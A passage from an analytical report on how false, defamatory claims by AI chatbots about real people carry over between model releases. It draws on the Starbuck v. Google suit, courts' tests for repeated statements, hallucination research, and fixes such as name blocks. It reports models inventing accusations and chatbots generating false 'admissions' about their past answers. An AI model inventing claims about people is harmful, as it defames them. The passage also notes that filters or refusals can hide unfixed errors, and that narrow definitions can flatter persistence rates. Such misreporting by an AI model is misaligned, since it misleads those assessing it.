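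On the day of the suit, a Google spokesman said that most of the claims related to Bard hallucinations that the company had worked to address in 2023 (Brittain, 2025, *Conservative activist sues Google over AI-generated statements*). PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025) took this to mean that the disputed answers came from an earlier system. If Starbuck's dates are right, that can't be true of the 22 statements, which all come from 2025, but it may well be true of the Spencer claim. Google could have fixed that error while its later models produced new ones about the same man. In that case, each side would be right under its own rule for what counts as the same error.

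### Counting the repeats

The Gemma and Gemini statements can show how much the choice of rule matters. The table compares each of the six statements that Starbuck attributes to Gemini with the closest of Gemma's 15.

| Gemini's alleged statement (2025) | Closest Gemma statement | Same proposition? | Same core claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August: a woman accused Starbuck of raping her in 2010 | Several women accused Starbuck of sexual assault | No | Yes |
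| 27 August: Starbuck was near the Capitol on 6 January and took part in the riot | The same | Yes | Yes |
| 9 September: several women in the music industry accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct | Several women accused Starbuck of sexual assault and harassment | No | Yes |
| 1 October: Starbuck committed several sexual assaults | Several women accused Starbuck of sexual assault | No | Yes |
| 9 October: Starbuck has a 2001 conviction for assault | Starbuck has a conviction for violating a restraining order | No | Unclear |
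| 9 October: Starbuck's sexual misconduct included assaulting a minor | Someone accused Starbuck of raping a minor | No | Yes |

In the passages Starbuck quotes, no Gemini sentence repeats a Gemma sentence word for word, so there are no repeats under the same-words rule. There is one under the same-proposition rule, five or six under the same-core-claim rule, and six under the same-entity rule. The same-core-claim count depends on how the core claim was recorded. The claim of an assault conviction is a repeat if the record was "Starbuck has a criminal conviction", but not if it was "Starbuck violated a restraining order".

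The persistence rate is the number of repeated errors divided by the number of old errors, so the rule also changes the denominator. Under the same-core-claim rule, Gemma's 15 statements reduce to nine errors, about sexual misconduct towards women, abuse of minors, abuse of a nanny, a false claim of military service, abuse of a partner, the riot, stalking, a criminal record, and misconduct in the adult film industry.

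| Rule | Distinct errors in Gemma's 15 statements | Also among Gemini's six | Persistence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Same proposition | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| Same core claim | 9 | 3 or 4 | 33% or 44% |
| Same entity | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The same 21 statements give a rate from 0% to 100%, depending on the rule for matching errors. Another reader could reasonably classify the film-industry claims as sexual misconduct and count eight initial errors instead of nine, but that would change the result much less than switching rules.

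These figures illustrate the rules and do not measure Google's products. Starbuck's lawyers chose the statements, and a claim missing from their list may still have been common in Gemini's answers. The complaint also quotes few of the questions. Gemma said that at least eight women had come forward when it was asked how many victims Starbuck had, a question that took the accusations for granted. If a user asked Gemma that question and Gemini a neutral one, a difference between their answers would be weak evidence that the models differ.

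Summaries can also change a claim. On 21 August Gemma described an image that appeared to show Starbuck in a doorway of the Capitol. The complaint lists this as a statement that he was "inside the Capitol building", and the court lists it as a repeat of the claim that he was involved in the riot. The three propositions differ but share one core claim. An error record should contain the original answer so that later testers don't compare new answers with a lawyer's paraphrase.

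A second suit contains a clearer repeat. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that in May 2025 an overview cited Wikipedia and described him as serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions. Thirteen months later, in June 2026, another overview allegedly gave him the same sentence in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. The details differ, but the core claim is the same. A simple search for "serving a life sentence without parole" would have found the repeat, so matching words is a useful first check when a falsehood comes with a stock phrase.

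### What the court made of warnings about Bard

Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He offers his posts about Bard as part of that proof. Google objected that the posts concerned an older product and statements he was not suing over.

On 24 July 2026 the Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The judge acknowledged both of Google's points but would not "completely disregard" the posts, partly because no binding precedent made them worthless as evidence. The judge found the merger of Bard into Gemini "especially relevant" because it meant the two systems might be less separate than Google suggested and "may share a defamatory design". The merger gave the court a possible link between Bard's claims and the later ones, even though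 their content differed.

The ruling is a weak basis for any general rule. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's allegations and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed, and the judge did not decide whether the posts were strong evidence. The merger of two products is also little evidence of whether their models share weights or only some training text. If the case gets that far, evidence from Google could show which of these they share.

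The lawyers' letters of July and August 2025 matter more, because Google received them before any of the 22 statements appeared. The first statement came two days after the second letter. The judge had not seen the letters but thought they might have identified "the same 22 representations". At most, they described earlier answers that made the same claims, so the judge's scenario depends on a rule for when two answers count as the same, which the opinion doesn't give. If a letter complained that Google's AI had invented accusations of sexual assault, Gemini's story of 26 August about a rape in 2010 is a repeat under the same-core-claim rule but a new error under the same-proposition rule.

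Starbuck also relies on the chatbots' output about their own past answers. Bard, for example, generated a statement that it had been producing falsehoods about him since October 2023. The judge was willing to consider such "admissions" for now. Volokh, in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, doubts that they are evidence of anything. Volokh's view is safer for tracking errors, because a chatbot's account of its past answers comes from the same process that produced the invented accusers. Such accounts should not go into a test history.

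### How courts decide that a banned statement has returned

A court that bans a statement faces much the same problem as a developer, since anyone can rephrase it. In 2016 a Facebook user posted a comment defaming Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the Austrian Greens' parliamentary party. A Vienna court ordered Facebook to stop distributing photographs of her alongside the same assertions or words of equivalent meaning. An appeal court kept the ban on identical assertions but limited the ban on equivalent ones to posts that someone had brought to Facebook's attention. Austria's Supreme Court then asked whether EU law allowed such broad orders.

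The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) allows a national court to ban equivalent content, within limits. The message must be "essentially unchanged", because a defamatory post is illegal because of its message, not its exact words. If the ban covered only the exact words, people could evade it with slight changes, and the victim would have to keep suing. The order must also specify what Facebook should look for, such as the person's name and the content. The differences must be small enough that Facebook can rely on automated tools, without making an "independent assessment" of each post.

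This test falls between "same proposition" and "same core claim". Under it, Gemini's version of the riot story would probably count as equivalent to Gemma's. An accusation by a newly named woman in another city probably would not, because a company hosting that post would have to find out whether the woman existed and what had happened. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law, reports that Facebook and digital rights activists attacked equivalent content as "a vague concept" that could restrict free expression. The judgment also concerns companies that store other people's posts, so it doesn't settle what a developer must do about its own model's answers.

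German courts have a similar doctrine, the *Kerntheorie* (core theory). In OLG München's *Unzulässige identifizierende Verdachtsberichterstattung* (2024), a man sued a publisher that had named him in reports of a criminal investigation. The Munich court explained that a ban on a statement also covers later versions with the same core meaning. Following Germany's Federal Court of Justice, it reasoned that a ban limited to identical wording would be much harder to enforce.

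The publisher had run nearly the same articles on two websites, and the man had sued separately over each. The publisher argued that the second suit duplicated the first. The court disagreed because publication on another platform was a separate event, although a ban won in one suit would have covered the articles in the other. Whether two statements counted as the same depended on why the court was asking. Similarly, if the claim about Keller appears both in the app and through the API, a developer can record it as one error but still has to test both places.

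The Munich court noted that the core includes only what the first court examined and ruled on, and that it remains an open question whether the core theory, strictly speaking, applies to written reporting at all. In *Urteil vom 4. Dezember 2018* (2018), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) declined to extend a ban to milder statements that revealed less. That case concerned true facts about someone's private life, but the same caution makes sense for false claims. "Police once questioned Keller about fraud" is milder than "Keller has a conviction for fraud", and her criminal record certificate does not disprove the milder claim.

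### Matching claims by software

A developer with 5,000 records and 300 answers for each would need to compare 1.5 million answers with core claims at every release. Software has to do most of this comparison, usually in two steps.

The first step is entity linking, which means deciding whom a name refers to. The program compares the answer with the identifying details in the record, so that an answer about the novelist Maria Keller isn't counted as an error about the accountant of the same name. This comparison can fail when the model has invented those details too. If an answer gives the accountant the wrong age and employer, the program may classify it as being about someone else and discard a repeat of the error.

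The second step tests whether the answer implies the core claim, a task researchers call natural language inference. A language model receives two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "Keller served two years for embezzling from a hospital" implies the core claim that Keller has a conviction for fraud, but the core claim doesn't imply anything about a hospital. The same-core-claim rule requires implication only from the answer to the core claim, whereas the same-proposition rule requires it in both directions, so two answers that differ in a detail don't match under the second rule.

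Such a program could mislabel Starbuck's examples in several ways. When a user pressed Gemma about its accusations, it allegedly withdrew the claim of sexual abuse but then said the invented women had complained of workplace mistreatment. That answer uses most of the same words as the original error while denying it, and adds a new error. A single label for the whole answer would be at least partly wrong, so the program should first split the answer into separate claims.

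Insinuation is harder to judge. Gemma allegedly stated that Starbuck's name was in the flight logs of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's jet, "but the context is debated". A reader may well take this as an accusation, but it strictly implies only that Starbuck flew on the jet. Programs and people can also confuse an accusation with an act. Gemma described a woman who in November 2023 accused Starbuck of abusing her as a teenager, and the complaint listed this as abuse that took place in November 2023.

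Even a small rate of wrong flags matters when the threshold is low. Suppose a program correctly flags 95% of the answers that assert the fraud claim about Keller and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If none of a new release's 300 answers makes the claim, the program will still flag about six of them. Under Record 0417, the error counts as present when more than 2% of answers are flagged, which means seven or more, so such a release would be wrongly counted as having the error about 39% of the time.

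A person can read six flagged answers in minutes, so checking them is quick when there are few. For Model 2.0, the program would find about 26 of the 27 false answers, and a person would discard the five or six wrong flags. Before relying on a program, the developer should measure both of its error rates on answers that people have already labelled, including denials and answers about namesakes. It should also use the same program for the old and new releases, because otherwise an improvement in the program could look like a change in the model.

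### The best rule and what it costs

The same-core-claim rule fits how models vary their answers and how courts treat repeated statements. With one addition suggested by the courts' limits, the rule is that a later answer is the same error if it concerns the same entity, asserts the core claim the developer wrote down before testing, and is false on the evidence already in the record.

The last condition keeps the developer from assuming that a new story is false because an old one was. Keller's certificate of 2 February 2026 disproves a conviction in 2019 or 2021, but the developer would need a newer certificate before counting an answer that dates the conviction to June 2026. Proof that Starbuck was in Tennessee on 6 January 2021 would rule out every version of the riot story, whatever video or image the model cites.

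A damaging claim with a different central allegation gets its own record, linked to the other records about the same person. In Starbuck's case, the claim about the alleged shooting of 17 October would be a new error.

The rule takes work, since someone has to write each core claim and settle the doubtful matches. The developer could also use it to make its results look better than they are. If a core claim is narrow, such as "Keller has a conviction for embezzling from a charity", most repeats would count as new errors, which would lower the persistence rate. An outside tester who can't see the core claims can't tell whether the rate is low because the developer fixed the errors or because it defined them narrowly.

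The larger harm is to the person concerned. Under this rule, the Spencer claim may count as repaired, and five or six of Gemma's nine errors are missing from Gemini's list, but Starbuck says Google's AI was still calling him a criminal in October 2025. Alongside the persistence rate, a developer should therefore publish the share of people with a known error who are still the subject of any damaging false claim by the new release.

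## Why an error survives, disappears or returns in the next model

Whether a new model repeats an old model's error depends largely on where the error came from. If the old model was guessing, the new one will probably guess something else, but if both learned the falsehood from the same article, the new one is likely to repeat it. An error can also disappear and come back because the developer changed how readily the model declines to answer, even if the model learned nothing new about the person.

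### Guessing about people whom the training text rarely mentions

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

Nobody can work out a birthday from other facts about a person, so a model can reliably give the right one only if the training text contained it. Kalai and colleagues use this to estimate a minimum error rate. They rely on a statistical method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be one not in the sample. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once. If people come up in questions about as often as in the training text, roughly one birthday question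 in five will concern someone whose birthday is not in that text. A model that answers anyway will almost always be wrong, so after pretraining, the first stage of training, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question no other example answers, *E* is the number of plausible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, roughly the gap between how often the model gives its more probable answers and how often those answers occur in the training text. With *s* at 20%, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the bound is 18%.

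The proof treats the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model's probability for it passes a threshold. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of classification errors, and no classifier can tell valid from invalid birthdays it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That paper also shows that no much higher bound holds in general, because a simple calibrated procedure has an error rate close to the share of facts seen once.

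The argument assumes that the missing facts follow no pattern, which is truer of birthdays than of careers. *Innovation* (2026), a later theory paper, describes a relaxed version in which some unseen statements can be more likely to be true than others, within a fixed factor. The bound also applies only to models that have had no training beyond pretraining. A model could avoid all these errors by replying that it doesn't know, and later training should teach it to do so. But Kalai and colleagues found that most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a developer that trains for high scores on them rewards guessing.

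If the argument is right, the same people will remain at risk of errors in the next model, but the invented details will change. The next model will probably learn from much of the same text, which rarely mentions these people. Kalai and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and got three different wrong titles with three different years.

How much the details change depends on how many wrong answers are plausible. If two models guess a birthday independently and evenly and both are wrong, they will give the same date about once in 364 times. An accountant named in reports of a fraud trial has only a few plausible roles, such as defendant, witness or adviser. Two unrelated models could both call Maria Keller the defendant, and the same-core-claim rule would count the error as persistent even though nothing had passed from one model to the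 other. The same applies to people with similar names. A model that confuses the two Battles can take details from only one other biography, so it is likely to repeat the same prison sentence each time.

The relevant kind of rarity is how seldom the particular fact is reported. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 questions of varying obscurity to 201 models, many of them about when institutions were founded or what computer scientists work on. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For entities with articles in five or fewer editions, the figures were 30% and 26%. Models can therefore still get a well-known organisation's less-reported facts wrong, which qualifies the idea that entities of middling prominence are most at risk.

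An error that comes from guessing can disappear when a later model has learned the fact. Li has long asked new models about Hackergame, a computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o invented names for its challenges. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from another company, listed nineteen real ones.

### Falsehoods passed from one model to the next

Developers reuse training text, so an article with a false claim about Keller could be in the data for several models. Kalai and colleagues use "garbage in, garbage out" for models copying errors from their training data, and note that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But few developers are likely to train specifically against a false story about one accountant. Such an error should keep its details from model to model, and models from several companies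 may share it.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) provide some evidence in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that copied errors are more stable. They put the same multiple-choice questions to 16 models in several formats, for example with the options reordered. When the format changed, Pythia-12B changed its answer to 20% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 50% of those in Med-HALT, which covers medicine, though its accuracy was fairly low on both. Ganesh and colleagues associate the stable wrong answers with myths and flawed sources in the training text, and the changeable ones with guessing. A tester could check this for Keller by rewording the question. The model has probably learned the story if the invented charity and the two-year sentence stay the same, and is probably guessing if they change each time.

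An outdated claim can survive like a copied one, because the old articles remain in the training text after the facts change. A later knowledge cutoff helps only if enough text reports the change, and newspapers often cover a conviction more fully than the appeal that quashes it.

A model can also learn falsehoods from another model's output, because developers use such output as training text. To look for signs of this, Li took questions about rare facts that two models both got wrong and counted how often their wrong answers matched. The median for pairs of models from different companies was zero. But Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, gave the same wrong answer as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 6 of 13 such questions, and the same as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano on 7 of 15. Li suspects that text generated with Llama, which many developers used to produce training text, had spread into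 other companies' training data. The evidence is weak, because Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models, a few of which would match this often by chance, and the models may have learned from the same web pages.

False answers can also reach a new model through the web. Suppose a user posts Model 1.0's answer about Keller on a forum, and the developer later collects that page as training text. Keller is so rarely mentioned that the post may be the only text on the subject, in which case the next model learns Model 1.0's chance guess. Even a correction can pass on the falsehood, since an article about Brian Hood's complaint has to mention both Hood and a prison sentence for bribery.

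An error that takes this route can skip a release. If the user posts the answer in June but Model 2.0's training text ends in March, the error may be absent from Model 2.0 and return in Model 3.0. Li's comparison doesn't show whether an error took this route or another. It is also unclear how often claims about real people pass between models this way.

### False statements rewarded in post-training

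After pretraining, developers train a model further to give useful answers. In one common method, reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. If the answer is correct, training makes the whole text more probable. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona while reasoning, retracts this, and then correctly names Everest as the highest mountain. Because the answer is correct, training also makes the false statement about Arizona more probable.

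The researchers tested whether models retain false statements from reasoning that led to correct answers. They used six downloadable models of up to 30 billion weights from the Qwen and Olmo families. They trained each on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and separately on 3,609 from QuALITY, which asks about particular articles and stories. Another model picked out the false statements. The researchers turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as an option, and checked at intervals during training how often the model being trained chose it. For comparison, they did the same with false statements the models had made about questions outside the training set, which earned no reward.

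Models chose a false statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average after it had been rewarded, compared with a rise of 0.17 points for unrewarded statements. Retraction made almost no difference, as models memorised retracted falsehoods within 0.08 points of the others. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "None of the above", models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward than before. A second pass through the training data did not generally erase the effect.

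The effect was strongest for the hardest questions, and the way the training method weights answers suggests why. The model answers each question several times, and the usual formula weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If only one of eight attempts is correct, it gets a weight of 2.65. If seven are correct, each gets 0.38. Training therefore strengthens a false statement made on the way to a correct answer about seven times as much in the first case as in the second. Questions about little-known people are often ones the model rarely answers correctly.

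A rise of five points is modest, and picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this, and add that the probability of generating the rewarded falsehoods also rose sharply. Although they followed models within a single course of training rather than across releases, their results suggest that post-training can turn a passing guess into a stable error. A later release would probably keep that error if it started from the same weights. A model trained from new random weights would lose it unless its training text included the old model's reasoning.

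### Misleading pages found by search

If an error comes from a web page, replacing the model may not affect it. Google's AI and ChatGPT both repeated the spoof ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists, even though different companies built the models. Such an error should appear in any model that retrieves the page and relies on it, and should end when someone corrects the page or the search engine stops returning it. It can therefore appear and disappear within one release, as Jeffery Battle says the false results about him did.

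A new model may still change the outcome by writing different search queries or judging sources better. Ganesh and colleagues found that retrieval can lower the overall error rate but make answers less consistent, because a small change in the question can bring up different pages. To tell whether an error comes from the model or the pages, a developer can save the pages the old model used and give them to the new one. If the new model makes the same false claim with those pages but not without them, the pages are the likely cause.

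### How often two models make the same mistake

The largest measurements of errors shared between models come from multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%, and agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even across companies.

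Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Because two good models often agree simply by both being right, they used a measure, CAPA, that corrects for this. CAPA is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. A CAPA of zero means no more agreement than chance. For example, if two models each give the right option an average probability of 60% on questions with four options, they should agree about 41% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 65% of the time, their CAPA is 0.40.

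These findings come from exams, so they are weak evidence that better models will keep more of the old false claims about people. An exam question offers at most nine wrong answers, some of them written to be tempting, while a question about Keller's past has no list of options. When models answer freely, they often fail on the same questions but give different answers. In *HalluScore* (2026), the factual errors of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 overlapped by 65.8%, but that figure counts any two false answers to the same question as an overlap. Overlap also varies with the kind of invention. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied software components that models made up while writing code in the programming language Rust, and found that 55% of the invented modules came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other inventions.

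Li comes closest to measuring successive releases. The table gives some of the results for questions about rare facts.

| Older and newer release | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | 49 | 25 | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | 21 | 7 | 33% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 22 | 7 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 33 | 3 | 9% |
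| GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 22 | 0 | 0% |

Li takes a high share as a sign that the newer release continued from the older one's weights. Anthropic's description of Opus 4.1 as a post-training update supports this. Li takes a share below 10% as a sign of a new training run or a greatly changed model. But the counts are small, and a low share is weak evidence of new weights. Nvidia built Nemotron-70B on Llama 3.1 70B, yet the two gave the same wrong answer on only 1 of 12 questions, perhaps because further training had changed how the model worded its answers.

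These shares are higher than persistence rates because they leave out questions that the newer model answered correctly or declined. If an older model made 60 errors, and the newer one got 21 of those questions wrong and repeated the older model's answer on 7 of them, the share in the table would be 33% but the persistence rate would be 12%. But Li asked each question once and counted only repeats of the same answer, so the method would miss a false claim of a conviction that returned with a different date, or one that appeared in only one answer out of five.

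For a fixed claim that a model either accepts or rejects, a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, leads directly to a persistence rate. If the older model accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and the newer one a share *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

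Dividing this by *p*₁ gives the persistence rate. Suppose the older model accepts 20% of false claims and the newer one 10%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, 10% of the old errors would persist. In one of their tests on 15 downloadable models, Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 within a family. At those correlations, about 26% and 32% of the old errors would persist. The newer model accepts 10% of all false claims in all three cases.

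If current models from several companies make the same false claim about Keller, they probably have a common cause, such as a shared article, shared search results or the same obvious guess. That cause is likely to affect the next release too. If other companies' models do not make the claim, that is little evidence about the developer's own next release, which may start from the same weights as the current one. Agreement between models is weak evidence that a claim is true. In one of the comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, so a developer shouldn't dismiss a complaint because a second model makes the same claim.

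### How an error disappears without repair and returns

A model that declines a question can't answer it falsely, whatever its weights contain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of them and got 75% wrong. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. It also gave slightly fewer correct answers (22% against 24%), so the errors fell because it guessed less.

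A later release can reverse such a change. In Li's test of one group of very rare facts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 19% of questions wrongly, compared with 3% for Sonnet 4, 7% for Sonnet 4.5 and 41% for Sonnet 4.6. On a slightly easier group, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet. An error that disappeared in Sonnet 4 could therefore easily be mistaken for one that Anthropic had corrected. The errors that came back were often different, though. Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same wrong answer to only 2 of the 15 rare-fact questions that both got wrong.

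Suppose successive releases of a model all make the fraud claim about Keller in 20% of the answers they give. If one release declines 95% of questions about her, the claim will appear in 1% of all replies, below the 2% threshold in her record, and the error will count as absent. If the next release declines only half, the claim will appear in 10% of all replies and count as a recurrence, though only the share of questions declined has changed.

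Web search can hide an error in the same way. With search on, Model 1.0 almost never made the claim about Keller, so the error would seem to be gone if the developer turned search on by default. It would return whenever the model answered without searching.

A tester who rewrites the prompts between releases can also make an error seem to disappear when the model would still make it in response to the old wording. Ganesh and colleagues found that changing the format of the questions in Med-HALT altered more than half of the answers, while overall accuracy varied by less than half a point. Keeping the prompts, search setting and sample size the same rules out this explanation, and recording refusals separately shows when a model has merely stopped answering.

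The table lists the predictions that follow from these mechanisms. Li's comparisons provide some support for the predictions about guessing and shared weights, while those about re-collected answers and merged identities are mostly inference.

| Kind of error | Likely mechanism | Expected fate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail with many plausible alternatives, such as a birthday or book title | Guessing about a rarely mentioned person | The person stays at risk, but the detail usually changes in a newly trained model |
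| Invented claim with few plausible alternatives, such as a role in a trial | Guessing from the same few associations | The core claim may recur even in unrelated models |
| Two people merged into one | Similar names in training text or search results | Likely to persist or recur with the same borrowed facts |
| False claim copied from an article | Reused training text | Likely to persist with its details, possibly across companies |
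| False AI answer that someone published | Re-collected text | May skip a release and return once the training text includes it |
| False statement rewarded in post-training | Memorisation in the weights | Likely to persist in releases built on those weights, and to disappear with new ones |
| False claim from a page found by search | Retrieval | Can survive any change of model, and ends when the page or its ranking changes |
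| Claim that was once true | Old training text | Fades once enough text reports the change, but may persist if little does |
| Any error held in the weights, in a model that declines more often or searches more | Refusal or retrieval hides the error | Disappears without repair, and may return when the model answers from its weights again |

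## What counts as a fix, and which fixes last

A developer that marks the error about Maria Keller as fixed could mean that its product no longer shows the fraud claim, that its model no longer produces it, or that the model no longer contains it. An error fixed in only one of these senses may well return with the next release. The difference also matters in law. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, has complained about false data that may stay in a model after the product stops showing them.

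### Shown, produced and held

Suppose the developer adds an output filter that catches 95% of the answers making the fraud claim. Model 1.0 still makes the claim in 20% of its answers, but users see it in only 1%. That is below the 2% threshold in Keller's record, so the error counts as absent from the app, although the model hasn't changed. If the next model makes the claim in half of its answers, users will see it in 2.5%, and the error will count as present again.

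How often a model makes the claim depends on the settings. Model 1.0 hardly ever called Keller a convicted fraudster with web search on, so a developer that kept search on for everyone could fairly say that its app had almost stopped making the claim. But another company using the same model through the API without search would still get the claim in one answer out of five. A developer should therefore test its model with search off and the system prompt removed before saying that the model no longer produces an error.

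It is harder to tell when a model holds a claim, because nobody can look it up in the weights. Suppose a repaired model never mentions fraud when asked for a profile of Maria Keller, but answers yes to "Is it true that Maria Keller has a fraud conviction?" The model may just be agreeing with the user. A tester can check by asking the same question about arson, which nobody has accused Keller of. If the model answers yes to fraud 40 times out of 100 and to arson 4 times out of 100, it still holds something that links Keller to fraud.

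Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found this pattern in an experiment with 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. They trained eight downloadable models on ten paraphrases of each fact, then replaced the answer in every paraphrase and continued training. The models gave the new answer to open questions and almost never the old one. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still tended to answer yes, and they also answered yes for the new one. In a separate test, the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts instead. The models soon lost much of their ability to state the original facts but could still recognise many of them. A model can therefore stop stating an error that hasn't been fixed, and still confirm it when asked.

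The researchers saw a weaker version of this when they tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on the weekly US singles chart. Both models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the given position a week earlier or later.

A model can also make a false claim without having a stored belief to remove, for example when it is only guessing Keller's role in the trial or repeating a false web page.

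### Blocking a name

OpenAI's blocks on certain names in ChatGPT, which became widely known in late 2024, affected only what the app showed. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that a chat ended with an error message if the user typed one of the names anywhere in it. The chat also ended when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt didn't contain the name, so the filter must have been checking the model's output too.

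Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six blocked names: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, the television presenter David Faber and the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza. Techdirt dates the block on Hood's name to about a month after he threatened to sue. Scorza had explained online how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data under European privacy law, while Zittrain had made no known complaint.

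Turley's *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) is the fullest account by someone on the list. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment complaint against Turley, set on a trip to Alaska that never happened, and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article. Turley didn't sue, and says that OpenAI never got in touch and that the block lasted more than a year. The Washington Post found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, had repeated the accusation, which a filter inside ChatGPT could not have prevented.

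OpenAI has said little about its reasons. According to the Deccan Herald, it told reporters that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy, and that a tool had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. Techdirt considers most other explanations, including Ars Technica's, to be speculation.

The block on "David Mayer" affected everyone with that name. Some users thought it was meant for an heir to the Rothschild banking family. Techdirt thought the target was more likely a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a Chechen militant. Any other David Mayer who pasted a CV into ChatGPT would have had the chat cut off. TechRound says the blocks interfered with ordinary tasks. It also says researchers had hidden blocked names in images, which could be used to cut off someone else's chat. The blocks also stopped true answers, so nobody could learn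 from ChatGPT that Hood had exposed the bribery.

OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer's name within days. Entrepreneur then tested the other five names and still got errors. An article by the campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) suggests that Turley's name was still blocked in April 2025. It is unclear whether any of the blocks are still in place.

A block works well for keeping a fix in place from one model to the next. Hood's lasted at least a year and a half, during which OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT. But a tester who gets an error message should record the result as "blocked", because recording it as "absent" would make the model look repaired.

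### Supplying the correct answer

A developer can correct the answer users get without changing the model's weights. In Keller's case, it could store a note that the Marrenfeld accountant has no convictions, and have the software add that note to the model's prompt whenever a question concerns her.

This simple approach did better than every method of changing the weights that Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. After a long series of corrections, one model they tested, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights, used the stored notes to give the corrected answer to 90% of questions and 90% of reworded ones, compared with 46% and 35% under the best method of changing the weights. The notes also didn't change answers to unrelated questions, though looking up the notes made each answer slower.

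The notes worked less well when the model had to draw a conclusion from them, and 45% of those answers were correct. A note also helps only if the software finds it. A request for a list of Marrenfeld's best-known criminals doesn't mention Keller, so the software might not look her up, and the model could still put her on the list. But the developer can use the same notes with Model 2.0 from its first day, whatever its weights.

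Putting corrections in the system prompt avoids the lookup but takes up far more space. At 30 words each, 5,000 records would put 150,000 words before every question. The prompt would also name people alongside crimes they didn't commit, and users might be able to extract that list. This method therefore suits a few serious errors. The developer can copy the corrections into a new release but has to test them again, because the new model may follow them less closely.

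### Training the model to decline

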